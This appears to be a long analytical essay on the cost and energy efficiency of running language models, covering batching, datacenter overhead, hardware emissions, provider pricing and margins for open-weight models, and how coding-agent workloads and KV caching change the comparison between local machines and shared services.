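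Providers can reduce this loss of efficiency by running short and long requests on separate GPUs. If every GPU has to reserve memory for 64K tokens of context, even short requests run in small batches. Chen and colleagues estimate that dividing the GPUs into two groups by context length would produce about 2.5 times as many tokens per joule on requests recorded at Azure, 89% of which fit within 4K tokens. Replacing H100s with B200s would increase tokens per joule by a factor of about 1.7.

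### What lies outside the chip

Most studies count only the GPU's energy. Niu and colleagues found that GPUs used over 60% of a server's energy, so the whole server can use up to two-thirds more than its GPUs. Cooling and power conversion in the building add more. This overhead is usually measured by power usage effectiveness (PUE), the energy of the whole facility divided by the energy of its computing equipment. *Benchmarking System Dynamics AI Assistants* (2026) assumes a PUE of 1.25 for cloud services, while Guégain and Coignion (2026), in *The Battery Price of edge AI*, assume 1.56. At these PUEs, if GPUs use 60% of the server's energy, a token takes 2.1 to 2.6 times the energy measured at the GPU.

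Home machines have overheads too. The hobbyist's mini PC draws about 120 watts when its graphics chip uses 82, a ratio of 1.5. The old server draws about 500 watts when its GPUs use 278, a ratio of 1.8. Neither needs a cooling plant, so home machines have slightly less overhead than a datacenter, but the difference is small compared with the effect of batching.

Electricity prices vary more by place than by type of customer. The household rate of 15.7 cents is 31% above the US commercial average of 12 cents. Knoop and Holtmann put the average for businesses in the European Union at about 27 cents, ranging from about 10 cents in Scandinavia to 40 in Germany and Italy. A household in a cheap region can therefore pay less than a datacenter in an expensive one. Operators of large datacenters can also choose to build where electricity is cheap.

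All the electricity a computer uses becomes heat in the room. In a home with ordinary electric heaters, this heat replaces heating one for one, so inference adds nothing to the home's electricity use in winter. If the home instead has a heat pump that delivers three units of heat per unit of electricity, the computer's heat saves only a third of the electricity the computer uses. In summer, removing the heat with an air conditioner of similar efficiency adds about a third to the electricity used for inference. The hobbyist's old server stands in an unheated outbuilding in Minnesota, so its heat doesn't replace any heating. A datacenter's heat is useful only if someone nearby can take it, and its PUE already includes cooling.

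Electricity is a modest part of a provider's total cost. An H100 running at its full 700 watts accounts for about 1.5 kilowatts after including its share of the rest of the server and a PUE of 1.25. At 12 cents per kilowatt-hour, that is 17 cents an hour, compared with SemiAnalysis's estimate of $1.17 an hour for owning the chip. Low utilisation therefore costs the owner of a modern GPU more in hardware than in electricity. The old server is an exception, because it cost only about $2,500 and uses $470 of electricity a year when idle.

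### Does local inference take thirty times the resources?

Goedecke estimates a roughly thirtyfold difference in electricity per token by multiplying a factor for batching by a factor for better chips, but doesn't specify a model, context length or batch size. The chip factor comes from comparing an RTX 4090 with a B200. The B200 performs about three times as much arithmetic per watt and has just under four times the bandwidth per watt. Dividing thirty by these ratios gives a batching factor of about 7.5 to 10.

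The chip factor is reasonable for that pair but smaller for newer hardware. Based on rated power, a B200 has 2.6 times the bandwidth per watt of an RTX 5090. A complete server with eight B300 GPUs has only 1.5 times the bandwidth per watt of the RTX 5090, but this comparison excludes the power used by the computer that the consumer card needs.

The batching factor depends heavily on context length. The table uses the figures for Llama 3.1 70B to compare a full batch with a single user on the same eight H100s. The throughput gain is calculated from the amount of data the chips read per token, and the energy gain is the throughput gain divided by the rise in power. The last column multiplies the energy gain by a chip factor of 3.

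| Context | Requests in the batch | Throughput gain | Energy gain | Energy gain with better chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4K | 256 | 75 | 38 | 113 |
| 16K | 64 | 19 | 10 | 31 |
| 64K | 16 | 5.3 | 3.7 | 11 |
| 128K | 8 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 7 |

The figure of thirty is about right for this model at 16K of context, with 64 requests sharing eight GPUs. It is too low for short conversations and too high for very long contexts. To compare hardware costs, use the throughput column, because a chip costs the same whether it draws 300 watts or 600.

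The result does not depend much on full batches. At 16K, a provider with 32 requests instead of 64 would still use about a ninth of the energy per token that a lone user would on the same chips. A user who kept eight requests in progress would get about half the batching gain. The calculation covers only decode, and including prefill would bring the ratio closer to the chip factor alone. It also leaves out idle power, which on a rarely used machine can matter more than everything in the table.

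Measurements on consumer cards suggest that batching can save this much. Zähl, Dalipaj and colleagues (2026), in *Energy Efficiency of Locally Deployed LLMs*, ran 18 small models on an RTX 4060 Ti with Ollama, a program popular on personal computers. The smallest, with half a billion parameters, used 0.27 joules per token, and the 7-billion-parameter Mistral used about 2.4. On the RTX 5060 Ti, the next card in the same line, Knoop and Holtmann measured 0.061 joules per token for Qwen3-8B with 128 short requests at once, about 39 times less than Mistral used. The newer card and differences between the tests explain some of this gap, but if Zähl, Dalipaj and colleagues sent their prompts one at a time, as a single user would, batching probably explains most of it.

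Phones compare much better with datacenter machines. Guégain and Coignion ran the same small models, with 1 to 4 billion parameters, on a Pixel 8, an iPhone 14 and a server with an A100, an older datacenter GPU. The A100 used 5.4 times as much energy per token when it handled prompts one at a time as when it handled 100 together. The phones used about three times as much as the A100 did with 100 prompts, so they were more efficient than an A100 serving a single user. The chip factor favours the local device here, because a phone chip draws little power and an A100 is far bigger than these models need.

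The factor of three is based on a server figure that covers only the GPU and processor, and a phone figure that excludes charger losses. With the paper's own allowances for chargers, networking and cooling, the gap shrinks to about two. *A Measurement Study of LLM Inference Trade-offs Across Edge Continuum Hardware* (2026) found that NVIDIA's low-power Orin computer used less energy in a benchmark than a server with a GPU, even though the server's figure left out its memory, fans and power-supply losses. A low-power chip can thus make up for the lack of batching when the model is small or the server has few requests to batch.

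The best published comparison for large models is too rough to be conclusive. *Benchmarking System Dynamics AI Assistants* estimates that a Mac Studio drawing 140 watts uses 3.7 to 6.4 times as much energy per query as a cloud service. But the two sides run different models, and the cloud figure of 7.2 joules per output token is an assumption. Chung and colleagues measured as little as 0.4 joules per token for a 235-billion-parameter model on four B200s. Tripling that to cover the rest of the server and the building gives 1.2 joules, a sixth of the assumed figure, so the Mac could easily use thirty times as much energy as the cloud service.

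### Emissions from making the hardware

Making a chip also causes emissions, and low utilisation spreads them, like the purchase price, over fewer tokens. Guégain and Coignion included manufacturing and found that a token caused about five times as many emissions on the iPhone as on the batched server, and about seven times as many on the Pixel. Manufacturing accounted for more than 80% of the phones' total.

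That share depends on how the paper allocates manufacturing emissions to tokens. It assumes that a phone lasts for 1,000 full battery charges, and that every charge used for inference brings the phone's replacement closer. For the iPhone, manufacturing then adds 3.8 kilograms of carbon dioxide for each kilowatt-hour from the battery, while the electricity itself adds 0.58 at the world-average mix. The server would still have lower emissions if the battery lasted for 2,000 charges. But many people replace a phone because it is old, broken or out of fashion, and in those cases inference causes no extra manufacturing. Without the phones' manufacturing emissions, the paper's averages imply that the phones cause between one and two times the server's emissions.

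A desktop or server has no such battery, so utilisation matters directly. Guégain and Coignion estimate that manufacturing an A100 and its share of the surrounding server causes 542 kilograms of emissions. The table spreads these emissions over three years for a server that is busy 80% of the time and one that is busy 2%. The calculation assumes a draw of 300 watts when busy and 80 when idle, with the same allowances for networking and cooling in both cases. The idle figure is Vadari's for an A100 with a program loaded.

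| Emissions per busy hour | Busy 80% of the time | Busy 2% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity while busy | 245 g | 245 g |
| Electricity while idle | 16 g | 3,210 g |
| Manufacturing | 26 g | 1,030 g |
| Total | 287 g | 4,485 g |

On the busy server, manufacturing adds about a tenth to the emissions from electricity. On the nearly idle one, manufacturing causes four times the emissions of the electricity used for inference, and idle power causes thirteen times those emissions. Switching the server off between requests would remove most of the total but not the manufacturing emissions, which the owner could lower per token only by using the machine more or keeping it longer.

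## From a provider's cost to the price a user pays

Batching and pooling lower a provider's costs, but they save the customer money only if the provider passes the savings on.

### Turning throughput into dollars

SemiAnalysis runs InferenceX, a public benchmark that measures how fast more than 1,000 datacenter chips of many types run open-weight models. SemiAnalysis' *Cost per million tokens* gives the formula that converts speed into money:

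cost per million tokens = H × 1,000,000 / (3,600 × R)

H is the full cost of one chip for an hour, and R is the number of tokens the chip processes per second. A GB300 chip costs a very large cloud company $2.31 an hour. If it processes 9,900 tokens a second, or about 36 million an hour, each million tokens costs the company 6.5 cents.

The table applies this to DeepSeek V4 Pro, the 1.6-trillion-parameter open-weight model, on GB300 chips. The fixed test, from SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeekv4 Pro 0813 1.6T · Performance per Dollar*, uses requests with about 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens. The agent test, with results from SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 1.6T · Performance per Dollar*, replays recorded sessions of a coding agent. Both tests count input and output tokens equally.

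| Test | Speed for each user | Cost per million tokens | Requests or sessions at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 66 tokens/s | $0.065 | 1,026 |
| Fixed | 120 tokens/s | $0.165 | 320 |
| Fixed | 173 tokens/s | $0.717 | 29 |
| Agent | 103 tokens/s | $0.008 | 415 |
| Agent | 168 tokens/s | $0.029 | 80 |
| Agent | 234 tokens/s | $0.11 | 2 |

In the fixed test, making the service 2.6 times as fast for each user multiplies the cost by eleven, because far fewer requests share the chips. At 200 tokens a second, the cost reaches $2.10 per million tokens, according to SemiAnalysis' *Inference Cost per Million Tokens*. In *InferenceX v2*, Patel, Quilici and Shan (2026) found a similar rise for an older model, DeepSeek R1, from about $0.56 per million output tokens at 50 tokens a second to about $4 at 125. They argue that this rise is enough to explain the high price of Anthropic's fast mode, without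 any special hardware.

The median agent request costs more to serve than a request in the fixed test, even though its cost per token is lower. It has 142,016 input tokens and 444 output tokens, according to SemiAnalysis' *Agentic Benchmark for LLM Inference*. The chips have already processed most of that input in earlier requests, and the cost per token is low because the benchmark counts those reused tokens too. At $0.008 per million tokens, the median agent request costs about 0.11 cents, roughly twice as much as a fixed-test request at $0.065 per million.

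The cheapest setups may also take too long to start responding. Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026) write in *AgentX* that most commercial services for agents deliver the first token within five seconds for 90% of requests, and that some of the setups with the highest throughput take much longer.

Better software can change these costs within weeks. In a September run of the agent test, SemiAnalysis measured $0.028 per million tokens at 111 tokens a second on the same type of chip. The current figure at nearly the same speed is less than a third of that. For DeepSeek R1 at 150 tokens a second, Patel and colleagues found that a form of speculative decoding cut the cost from $2.35 to $0.11. A host with mediocre software could therefore pay many times the benchmark cost for the same token.

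### Correcting for real utilisation

InferenceX's agent test keeps a fixed number of sessions going throughout the run, according to SemiAnalysis' *About InferenceX*, so the machines always have work. A real provider's machines are sometimes idle, so dividing the benchmark cost by utilisation gives a better estimate of its cost. At 40% utilisation, within the rough range of 35% to 50% estimated earlier for a large shared service, $0.065 becomes $0.16 and $0.008 becomes $0.02.

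This correction may be somewhat too large. Each user gets faster output when a machine is only partly filled, so a provider could plan for a slower, cheaper speed at full load and still average 66 tokens a second per customer.

But providers also need spare machines in case some fail. *Tokenomics, behind the scenes*, a blog post by the inference company Umans, cites an advertised reliability of 99.46% for a server with eight B200 chips. A large model that needs four such servers at once is available 97.86% of the time, so it is down for almost eight days a year. Umans calculates that a mixture of large and small groups of servers could cut this to about a minute a year while keeping about 85% of the peak capacity.

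### What providers charge for

Most providers charge separate rates for input, output and cached input. Cached input is text whose KV cache the provider still holds from an earlier request. The table shows prices per million tokens for DeepSeek V4 Pro from DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing* and Doubleword's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813*.

| Service | Cached input | New input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, peak hours | $0.044 | $1.32 | $3.96 |
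| DeepSeek, off-peak | $0.022 | $0.66 | $1.98 |
| Doubleword, immediate | $0.13 | $1.32 | $3.96 |
| Doubleword, delayed | $0.10 | $0.99 | $2.97 |
| Doubleword, within 24 hours | $0.07 | $0.66 | $1.98 |

In WEKA's *Optimizing AI Inference Economics*, an analyst from SemiAnalysis explains that these rates roughly follow how much hardware each kind of token uses. Output is the most expensive, and cached input is the cheapest because it skips the prefill. DeepSeek charges a thirtieth of its normal input rate for cached input. Anthropic and OpenAI charge a tenth, according to the cloud company DoiT.

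DeepSeek's peak hours cover 35 of the 168 hours in a week and match the morning and afternoon of a working day in China. Its lower price at other times helps fill the quiet hours. Doubleword's half-price 24-hour service also does this, because it lets the company run a job whenever it has spare capacity.

Some hosts also charge extra to process a customer's requests ahead of others. OpenRouter is a marketplace that passes requests to many hosts. Its page *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813* lists a priority tier at 50% above what appears to be the same host's standard price, and a "flex" tier at 20% below it. A higher price evidently does not guarantee more speed, since the late-November figures show the priority tier running at 52 tokens a second and the standard tier at 60. That difference may be chance, because the priority tier carried only 0.2% of the model's tokens.

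Subscriptions replace all these rates with a flat monthly fee. Light users pay more than their tokens would cost at those rates, and heavy users pay less. Providers therefore limit how much a subscriber can use in a given period. Anthropic added weekly limits to its Claude plans in 2025, after some subscribers ran its coding agent around the clock.

### Prices for the same model from different hosts

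OpenRouter lists 21 standard offers for DeepSeek V4 Pro from 17 hosts. Nine of the offers have a base price equal to DeepSeek's own peak rates of $1.32 for input and $3.96 for output, although three are discounted, one by 81%. Hosts that charge the full rates range in speed from 16 to 94 tokens a second.

The cheapest offer depends on the workload. The table combines the rates into a single price per million tokens for two workloads. The first has eight new input tokens for every output token, as in the fixed benchmark. The second follows the average request at Umans, which has about 134,000 input tokens, 96.8% of them cached, and 800 output tokens.

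| Offer (input / output / cached input) | Fixed workload | Agent workload |
|---|---|---|
| $1.32 / $3.96 / $0.044 | $1.61 | $0.108 |
| $0.66 / $1.98 / $0.022 | $0.81 | $0.054 |
| $0.111 / $4.44 / $0.097 | $0.59 | $0.123 |
| $0.285 / $4.30 / $0.284 | $0.73 | $0.308 |
| $0.25 / $0.75 / $0.008 (81% off) | $0.30 | $0.020 |

The host that charges 11 cents for input is 63% cheaper than DeepSeek's peak rates on the fixed workload but 14% more expensive on the agent workload, because it gives hardly any discount for cached input. Customers who compare only the headline input price can therefore end up paying more.

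Customers also usually pay much less than the headline price. On the five most-used offers, they paid an average of 8 to 26 cents per million input tokens after discounts and caching.

### Estimating the margin

A provider's gross margin is the share of the price left after the cost of serving the request. The next table shows estimated margins for the fixed workload at 40% utilisation, using the benchmark costs at 66 tokens a second. The rents come from Kim's *GPU Unit Economics*, which reports up to $3.25 an hour for a B200 on a multi-year contract and about $6 on demand.

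| Hardware | Cost per million tokens | Margin at $1.61 | Margin at $0.81 | Margin at $0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GB300, owned by a very large company | $0.16 | 90% | 80% | 47% |
| B200, rented at $3.25 an hour | $0.34 | 79% | 57% | −12% |
| B200, rented at $6 an hour | $0.63 | 61% | 22% | −108% |

At DeepSeek's peak rates, every row leaves a large margin. A company that owned its GB300s could cover their cost at 4% utilisation. At the 81% discount, however, a host on rented chips would probably lose money. The last row is somewhat pessimistic, since a customer who rents on demand can return chips when demand is low.

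The agent workload gives similar results. Running it on owned GB300s at 40% utilisation costs $0.02 per million tokens, which leaves a margin of about 81% at DeepSeek's peak rates, 63% off-peak and none at the 81% discount.

These estimates cover only the hardware, its power and its housing. Engineers, sales, spare machines and storage for KV caches all reduce the margin, and hosts rarely publish what they spend on them or how full their machines are. The margin also depends on the choice of hardware. *Tokenomics, behind the scenes* uses InferenceX data to compare two hardware setups for running Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, for agents. On one B300 server, a million tokens cost between 6 and 40 cents, depending on speed. On two B200 servers, they cost between 70 cents and $2. The market price was about 50 cents, so a host could make a profit with the B300 server but would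 lose money on every request with the B200 servers.

Utilisation can matter just as much. Patel and colleagues estimated that Crusoe, a host of DeepSeek R1, earned margins of up to 83% on input and 45% on output, ignoring downtime and idle capacity. With eight input tokens per output token, the combined margin would be about 71%. At 40% utilisation, it would fall to about 26%.

DeepSeek published a detailed account of its service's costs and potential revenue in March 2025. Over 24 hours, the service used an average of about 227 servers with eight H800 chips each, which would cost $87,072 at an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour. Revenue would have been $562,027 if every token had earned the full price of R1, giving a theoretical margin of 85%. DeepSeek said that its real revenue was much lower because its app was free, it charged less for its other main model and it gave discounts at night.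 It also moved servers to research at night, when demand was low, and did not count those hours as an inference cost.

Later evidence suggests that a margin of this size is possible for an efficient host but not typical. Kim cites a report in The Information that Together, a large host of open-weight models, had a gross margin of about 45%. SemiAnalysis reports that inference margins have since risen from under 40% to over 70%, even though the average token price has fallen sharply.

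### Do investors pay for cheap tokens?

A common objection is that shared services look cheap only because investors cover their losses, and that prices will rise once the money runs out. OpenAI's accounts seem to support this. The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026) reports third-quarter revenue of $10 billion and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, so the company spent about $20.9 billion.

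That total includes research, training new models, staff and free users as well as serving paying customers. If serving paying customers cost $5 billion, they brought in twice that, and OpenAI spent the other $15.9 billion on everything else. If it cost $12 billion, OpenAI lost money on them even before paying for research. The reported loss is compatible with both, so it doesn't show whether the price of a token covers the cost of producing it.

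Hosts of open-weight models provide a better test, because they can download the model without paying to train it. Their prices only have to cover serving and ordinary business costs, and the estimates above suggest that most of the listed prices do, though investors may still be paying for some of the deepest discounts. Kim thinks Together is probably far from profitable overall, despite its 45% gross margin. But even if Together's serving costs doubled, a price rise of only about 10% would cover them.

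DeepSeek and its backers paid to train V4 Pro, and a host that charges less than DeepSeek may contribute nothing towards that cost. This is a subsidy, but local users get the same free weights, so it does not favour the shared service when both run the same model. If developers stopped publishing their models, hosts and local users would both be limited to the ones already released.

For closed models, the evidence is indirect. Goedecke estimates that a mid-sized model on older A100 chips costs about $1 per million output tokens to serve, including the hardware. GPT-5.4-mini sells for $4.50, so Goedecke finds claims of a 70% or 80% margin "extremely plausible". The comparison depends on the size of GPT-5.4-mini, which OpenAI has not disclosed. If it needed five times as much hardware as Goedecke's example, the margin would disappear. Companies such as OpenAI still probably make money on tokens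 sold at full price, because hosts serve very large open-weight models for less.

The objection is strongest for heavily used subscriptions. At GPT-5.5's April price of $5 for input and $30 for output, with cached input at a tenth of the input price, an agent request like the average one at Umans would cost about 11 cents. Someone whose agent makes one such request a minute during working hours would make 9,600 a month, which would cost about $1,060 at full price. If serving costs 30% of that price, the provider would spend about $320 and lose about $120 a month on a $200 plan, although the same requests would be very profitable at full price.

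A light user has the opposite effect. Ten chat messages a day, each with 2,000 input tokens and 400 output tokens, would come to about $6.60 a month at the same rates and cost the provider about $2. On a $20 plan, seven such subscribers would cover the loss on the heavy user. A provider can therefore charge a heavy user far less than cost without help from investors, as long as enough other subscribers use the plan lightly. But those terms may not last, because the provider can tighten the limits at any time.

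### Who benefits from low costs

When many hosts sell the same model, a host that charges too much can lose its customers to another within minutes. Open-weight models now make up 75% of the tokens that pass through OpenRouter, up from 27%, according to Galaxy's *Inference Market (and Micro) Structure*. Yet prices have not fallen to the estimated cost. The most-used offer for V4 Pro, with 22% of the tokens, costs $5 for output, more than almost any other, but it is also the fastest, at 105 tokens a second. The offer with the 81% discount has only 9% of the tokens.

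DeepSeek has cut and then raised its own prices. In April 2026, V4 Pro cost $1.74 for input and $3.48 for output, according to the blogger Simon Willison. DeepSeek later cut these prices to a quarter, $0.435 and $0.87. In August, DeepSeek (2026) released the finished version of the model and introduced the current rates. At peak hours, these are three times the reduced price for input and 4.6 times for output. Serving costs probably did not rise nearly as much. Galaxy reports that GPU rents jumped after recent open-weight releases, but software was improving quickly at the same time. Strong demand more likely explains most of the price increase.

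A shared service can be cheaper for a user than owning a machine, even if the provider takes a large margin. Suppose a provider produces a token for a thirtieth of what it costs a lone user. At a 50% margin, the provider's price is a fifteenth of the lone user's cost, and at a 90% margin it is a third. How the provider and customer split the saving depends on competition. For open-weight models, the provider's share is limited because customers can switch to another host, rent a GPU or buy their own machine.

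The maker of a closed model does not face that limit, so its lower costs need not lead to lower prices. Google, for example, pays about $1.03 an hour to run its own Ironwood chip and charges outside customers more, according to SemiAnalysis' *Internal vs external TCO*, but it does not have to pass the saving on to users of its Gemini models. Rival models still put some pressure on prices, because customers who consider them interchangeable can choose the cheapest. In Willison's April comparison, GPT-5.5 cost $30 per million output tokens, Claude Opus 4.7 cost $25 and Gemini 3.1 Pro cost $12. Customers who need a particular model have to pay what its maker charges.

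## How agents change the calculation

The main weakness of a local machine is that one user cannot keep it busy. Someone who chats with a model sends a few short requests an hour. With a coding agent, the same person can set off dozens of model calls with one instruction and leave the agent to work alone. Agents process far more tokens than chat users, but the machine has already processed nearly all of those tokens in earlier calls, so agents may not keep it busy either. How much of its capacity they use depends mostly on how people run them.

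### The agent's loop

Suppose a programmer asks an agent to repair a failing test. The agent program sends the model the instruction and a description of the available tools. The model replies with a tool call, such as a command to run the test. The agent program runs the command, adds the result to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back. The model's next reply may be a call to open a file or change a line of code, and the loop continues until the model replies without a tool call.

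The model retains nothing between calls, so each call has to include everything that came before. Prefix caching makes this practical by reusing the KV cache from earlier calls, so that only the new text needs prefill.

*TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) collected the logs of 43 developers who used the coding agents Claude Code (Anthropic) and Codex (OpenAI) over roughly eight months. The logs cover about 4,300 sessions and 357,000 model calls. On average, one instruction from a developer led to nearly nine model calls and eleven tool calls. The median model call had 119,000 cached input tokens, 875 new ones and 214 output tokens. Across the dataset, 95.7% of input tokens came from the cache.

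The conversation grew with almost every call. In about 10% of sessions it came close to the model's context limit, so the agent replaced it with a summary and continued from that.

A developer may supervise one agent through this loop, reading its work and answering its questions. Some developers run several agents in parallel on separate tasks. Others leave agents to work through a queue of tasks day and night without supervision.

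### How much one developer uses

TraceLab's developers received 186.9 million output tokens over eight months, or about 4.3 million each. Eight months is about 21 million seconds, so each developer received an average of 0.2 output tokens per second. A DGX Spark running OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b generates about 36 tokens per second for a single request, according to Bhimani and colleagues. It could therefore generate the average developer's tokens in less than 1% of the eight months.

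This average is correct only if all 43 developers took part for the whole eight months. Someone whose logs cover only one month would have used the same number of tokens eight times as fast. Counting only working hours, at 160 a month, raises the average to about 0.9 tokens per second. At list prices, the mean session cost $9.70 and the median 61 cents, so a few very long sessions account for much of the total use. The developers were researchers recording their own work, and other programmers may use agents more or less.

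For each output token, the models processed about 12 uncached input tokens and reused 280 cached ones. The cost of an agent's work therefore depends heavily on how much of its input can be reused from the cache.

### What happens during a pause

An agent spends most of a session waiting. In TraceLab, the model was generating for only 3.3% of total session time, while waiting for the developer took up 92.3%. Some developers left sessions open for days, which exaggerates the waiting. When Zhu and colleagues counted at most an hour of each pause, the model's share rose to 14.5%.

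*From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (Chang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in 35,037 sessions from one day of a coding agent in production. In the median session, the model or a tool was working 20% of the time. Most pauses lasted between one and ten minutes, though some lasted overnight.

When an agent pauses, a local machine sits idle unless its owner has other work for it, while a shared service can process other customers' requests. But the paused session's KV cache still takes up memory that those requests could use. Zhu and colleagues calculated how much memory a provider would need if it discarded each cache after a fixed waiting time.

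| Time before the cache expires | Input tokens found in the cache | Memory for waiting sessions, relative to active ones |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 85.4% | 0.7 |
| 5 minutes | about 94% | 1.9 |
| 1 hour | 98.6% | 5.1 |

The service that Chang and colleagues studied kept caches for five minutes, which is shorter than many of the pauses in sessions, and 59% of sessions lost their cache at least once. At Anthropic's list prices for Claude Opus 4.6, restoring lost caches made up 31.5% of the total cost. Keeping caches for an hour instead of five minutes takes 2.7 times as much memory for waiting sessions and saves prefill on only about 4% of input tokens.

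### Why cached input favours owners

Customers of a shared service pay for cached tokens every time the agent calls the model. The rate is low, but each call includes the same long conversation. At list prices, cached input made up 59.5% of spending in TraceLab, uncached input 29.2% and output 11.2%. An owner pays no fee for cached tokens, and can also keep a session's cache in memory while the developer is away. This is probably the best economic argument for running agents locally.

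Keeping the cache through pauses is the less valuable of the two benefits. Zhu and colleagues estimate that it would have cut the developers' bills by at most 12.8%. The other study's figure of 31.5% is higher partly because the service it examined discarded every cache after five minutes, whereas in TraceLab caches began to disappear after five minutes but some lasted up to an hour.

A customer can get part of this benefit too. Zhu and colleagues suggest that an agent program could send small requests during a pause to keep the cache from expiring. For Claude Opus 4.6, storing text in the cache costs $6.25 per million tokens and reading it costs $0.50. If each request keeps the cache for another five minutes, then for pauses of up to about an hour, refreshing the cache is cheaper than letting it expire.

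The fee for cached tokens varies widely between services. TraceLab's 59.5% is based on the prices of closed models, which nobody can run at home. The table divides TraceLab's tokens evenly among the developers and months, then applies two of the DeepSeek V4 Pro price lists from the previous section. It assumes the model would have needed the same number of tokens and the host would have kept the same caches.

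| Price list | Cached input | Uncached input | Output | Total per developer per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed models in TraceLab | $70 | $34 | $13 | $117 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, peak rates | $7 | $9 | $2 | $18 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, host with almost no cache discount | $43 | $2 | $2 | $48 |

At DeepSeek's peak rates, the average developer would pay about $7 a month for cached input, and half that off-peak, so avoiding this fee by running a model on one's own hardware saves very little. The saving is much larger compared with a host that hardly discounts cached tokens, but a customer with long sessions can choose another host. The saving on cached input therefore matters most to very heavy users, and to people who would otherwise pay for a closed model but are content with an open-weight one.

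### What the cache costs an owner

An owner pays for cached tokens by buying the memory that holds them. The published dimensions of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters, imply 262 kilobytes of cache per token at 16 bits. A 128,000-token conversation therefore takes up about 34 gigabytes, more than the total memory of an RTX 5090. A DGX Spark has room for only two or three such conversations after loading 4-bit weights and leaving some memory for other programs.

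Newer designs need a much smaller cache. The table scales Bhimani and colleagues' cache measurements to conversations of 119,000 tokens, the median length in TraceLab, assuming that cache size grows in proportion to conversation length.

| Model on one DGX Spark | Conversations of 119,000 tokens |
|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 4 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, 4-bit | 11 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, 4-bit | 22 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, 4-bit | 65 |

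A developer with one agent can therefore keep its cache in memory through a pause with any of these models. Memory becomes scarce when several agents run for a long time. Tiwari, Peter and colleagues (2026) recorded Claude Code sessions at their university lab for *CacheWise*, and the median session lasted 36 minutes. A session's cache kept growing and had to stay in memory throughout to be fully useful.

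Losing the cache is worse on a local machine because prefill is slow. A single Spark running Qwen3.6-27B processes 1,129 to 1,975 input tokens a second, depending on the precision. The 875 new tokens in a typical agent call take less than a second, but reprocessing all 119,000 tokens takes one to two minutes. The real wait would be longer, because Bhimani and colleagues measured these rates on prompts of at most 8,192 tokens, and each token takes more work in a longer conversation. For comparison, Zhu and colleagues estimate that Codex users typically waited about three seconds for the first token, usually with the cache intact.

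An owner can avoid some of these waits by saving idle caches to disk. The cache for a 119,000-token conversation with gpt-oss-120b takes up about 4.4 gigabytes. A drive that reads 5 gigabytes a second could restore it in about a second. Tiwari and colleagues tested a similar method on a server, moving caches between the GPUs and ordinary memory, and found it much faster than repeating the prefill.

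Even a cache that stays in memory slows the model down, because the chip has to read it again for every output token. With Qwen3-32B and 128,000 tokens of context, a Spark would need 123 milliseconds per token to read the cache, before reading any weights. This exceeds the 100-millisecond limit that Bhimani and colleagues set for interactive use. In gpt-oss-120b, half of the layers use only the latest 128 tokens, so reading a 119,000-token cache adds about 16 milliseconds to the 28 that each token otherwise takes. This lowers the speed from 36 tokens a second to about 23.

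Cached tokens also take up memory and reading time on providers' servers. Chang and colleagues measured a request with 10,000 tokens of context on a datacenter server, where it took 8.0 milliseconds per token. Adding one request with 128,000 tokens to the batch raised this to 11.1 milliseconds, and adding a second raised it to 14.4. Long conversations thus slow down every other customer's requests in the batch, which gives providers a good reason to charge for cached tokens. For an owner with one agent, the cache uses memory and reading time that would otherwise go unused, but with several agents, each agent's cache takes up memory and reading time that the others could use.

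### The three patterns on one desktop machine

The next calculation uses one DGX Spark running gpt-oss-120b. It peaked at 186 output tokens a second with 64 requests in progress. A single request runs at about 36 tokens a second, so batch fill is about 19% when one agent works alone. These speeds come from the benchmark, which used short prompts.

**One supervised agent.** The average model call in TraceLab produced 523 output tokens and took 11.5 seconds. On the Spark, the same call would take about 24 seconds with a long conversation in the cache. Allowing for the slower calls, the production traces imply that the model would be busy for about 15% of a session, and TraceLab implies about 25%. If the model is busy for 20% of a session, an agent that is open throughout a 160-hour working month gives the machine a duty cycle of 4.4%. TraceLab's average developer used agents less than this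 and would have kept the Spark busy for about 1% of all hours.

Suppose the developer supervises eight agent sessions, each using the model 20% of the time, independently of the others. At least one session is then generating for 83% of working hours (1 − 0.8⁸), which raises the duty cycle to 18%. An average of 1.6 sessions generate at once, or 1.9 when idle time is excluded, so the average batch is only about two.

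Bhimani and colleagues do not report the throughput for a batch of two, but other results allow an estimate. When the Spark had to meet the interactive standard, it completed 0.33 requests per second, or about 84 tokens per second, which is 45% of its peak. The time limits imply that it had four or eight requests in progress. A batch of two should fall between the 19% of peak reached with one request and this 45%, perhaps at 25% to 30%. The duty cycle is also optimistic, because a person with eight agents would take longer to reply to each than a person with one.

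When an agent works without a person in the loop, the model is busy most of the time. In *Agentic AI Workload Characterization*, Yuan, Nayak and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Code unsupervised on five sets of test tasks, using two open-weight models on a server with two H100 GPUs. The model accounted for 71% to 98% of the running time. A queue of similar tasks running day and night could give the Spark a duty cycle of about 90%.

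| Pattern | Duty cycle | Batch fill | Utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One supervised agent, working hours | 4% | 19% | 0.8% |
| Eight supervised agents, working hours | 18% | 25–30% | 5% |
| One unattended agent, day and night | 90% | 19% | 17% |
| Eight unattended agents, day and night | nearly 100% | up to 45% | up to 45% |

Running one agent day and night multiplies the duty cycle by about 20 but leaves batch fill at 19%, because the agent waits for each answer before it makes the next call. More than four-fifths of the machine's peak throughput remains unused. Running eight unattended agents at once can more than double the output from the same hours. If slow answers are acceptable, even larger batches of short requests could bring utilisation close to 100%.

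### How many agents fit on one machine

Long conversations make the last row of the table hard to reach. The Spark has room for about 514,000 cached tokens with gpt-oss-120b, or 64,000 for each of eight agents. In tests by Yuan and colleagues, conversations on one set of software tasks grew to between 69,000 and 80,000 tokens on average. Eight such conversations would probably not fit at full length. Even at 60,000 tokens each, the Spark would have to read almost 18 gigabytes of cache at every step. That alone takes 65 milliseconds, so output would fall well below 84 tokens a second.

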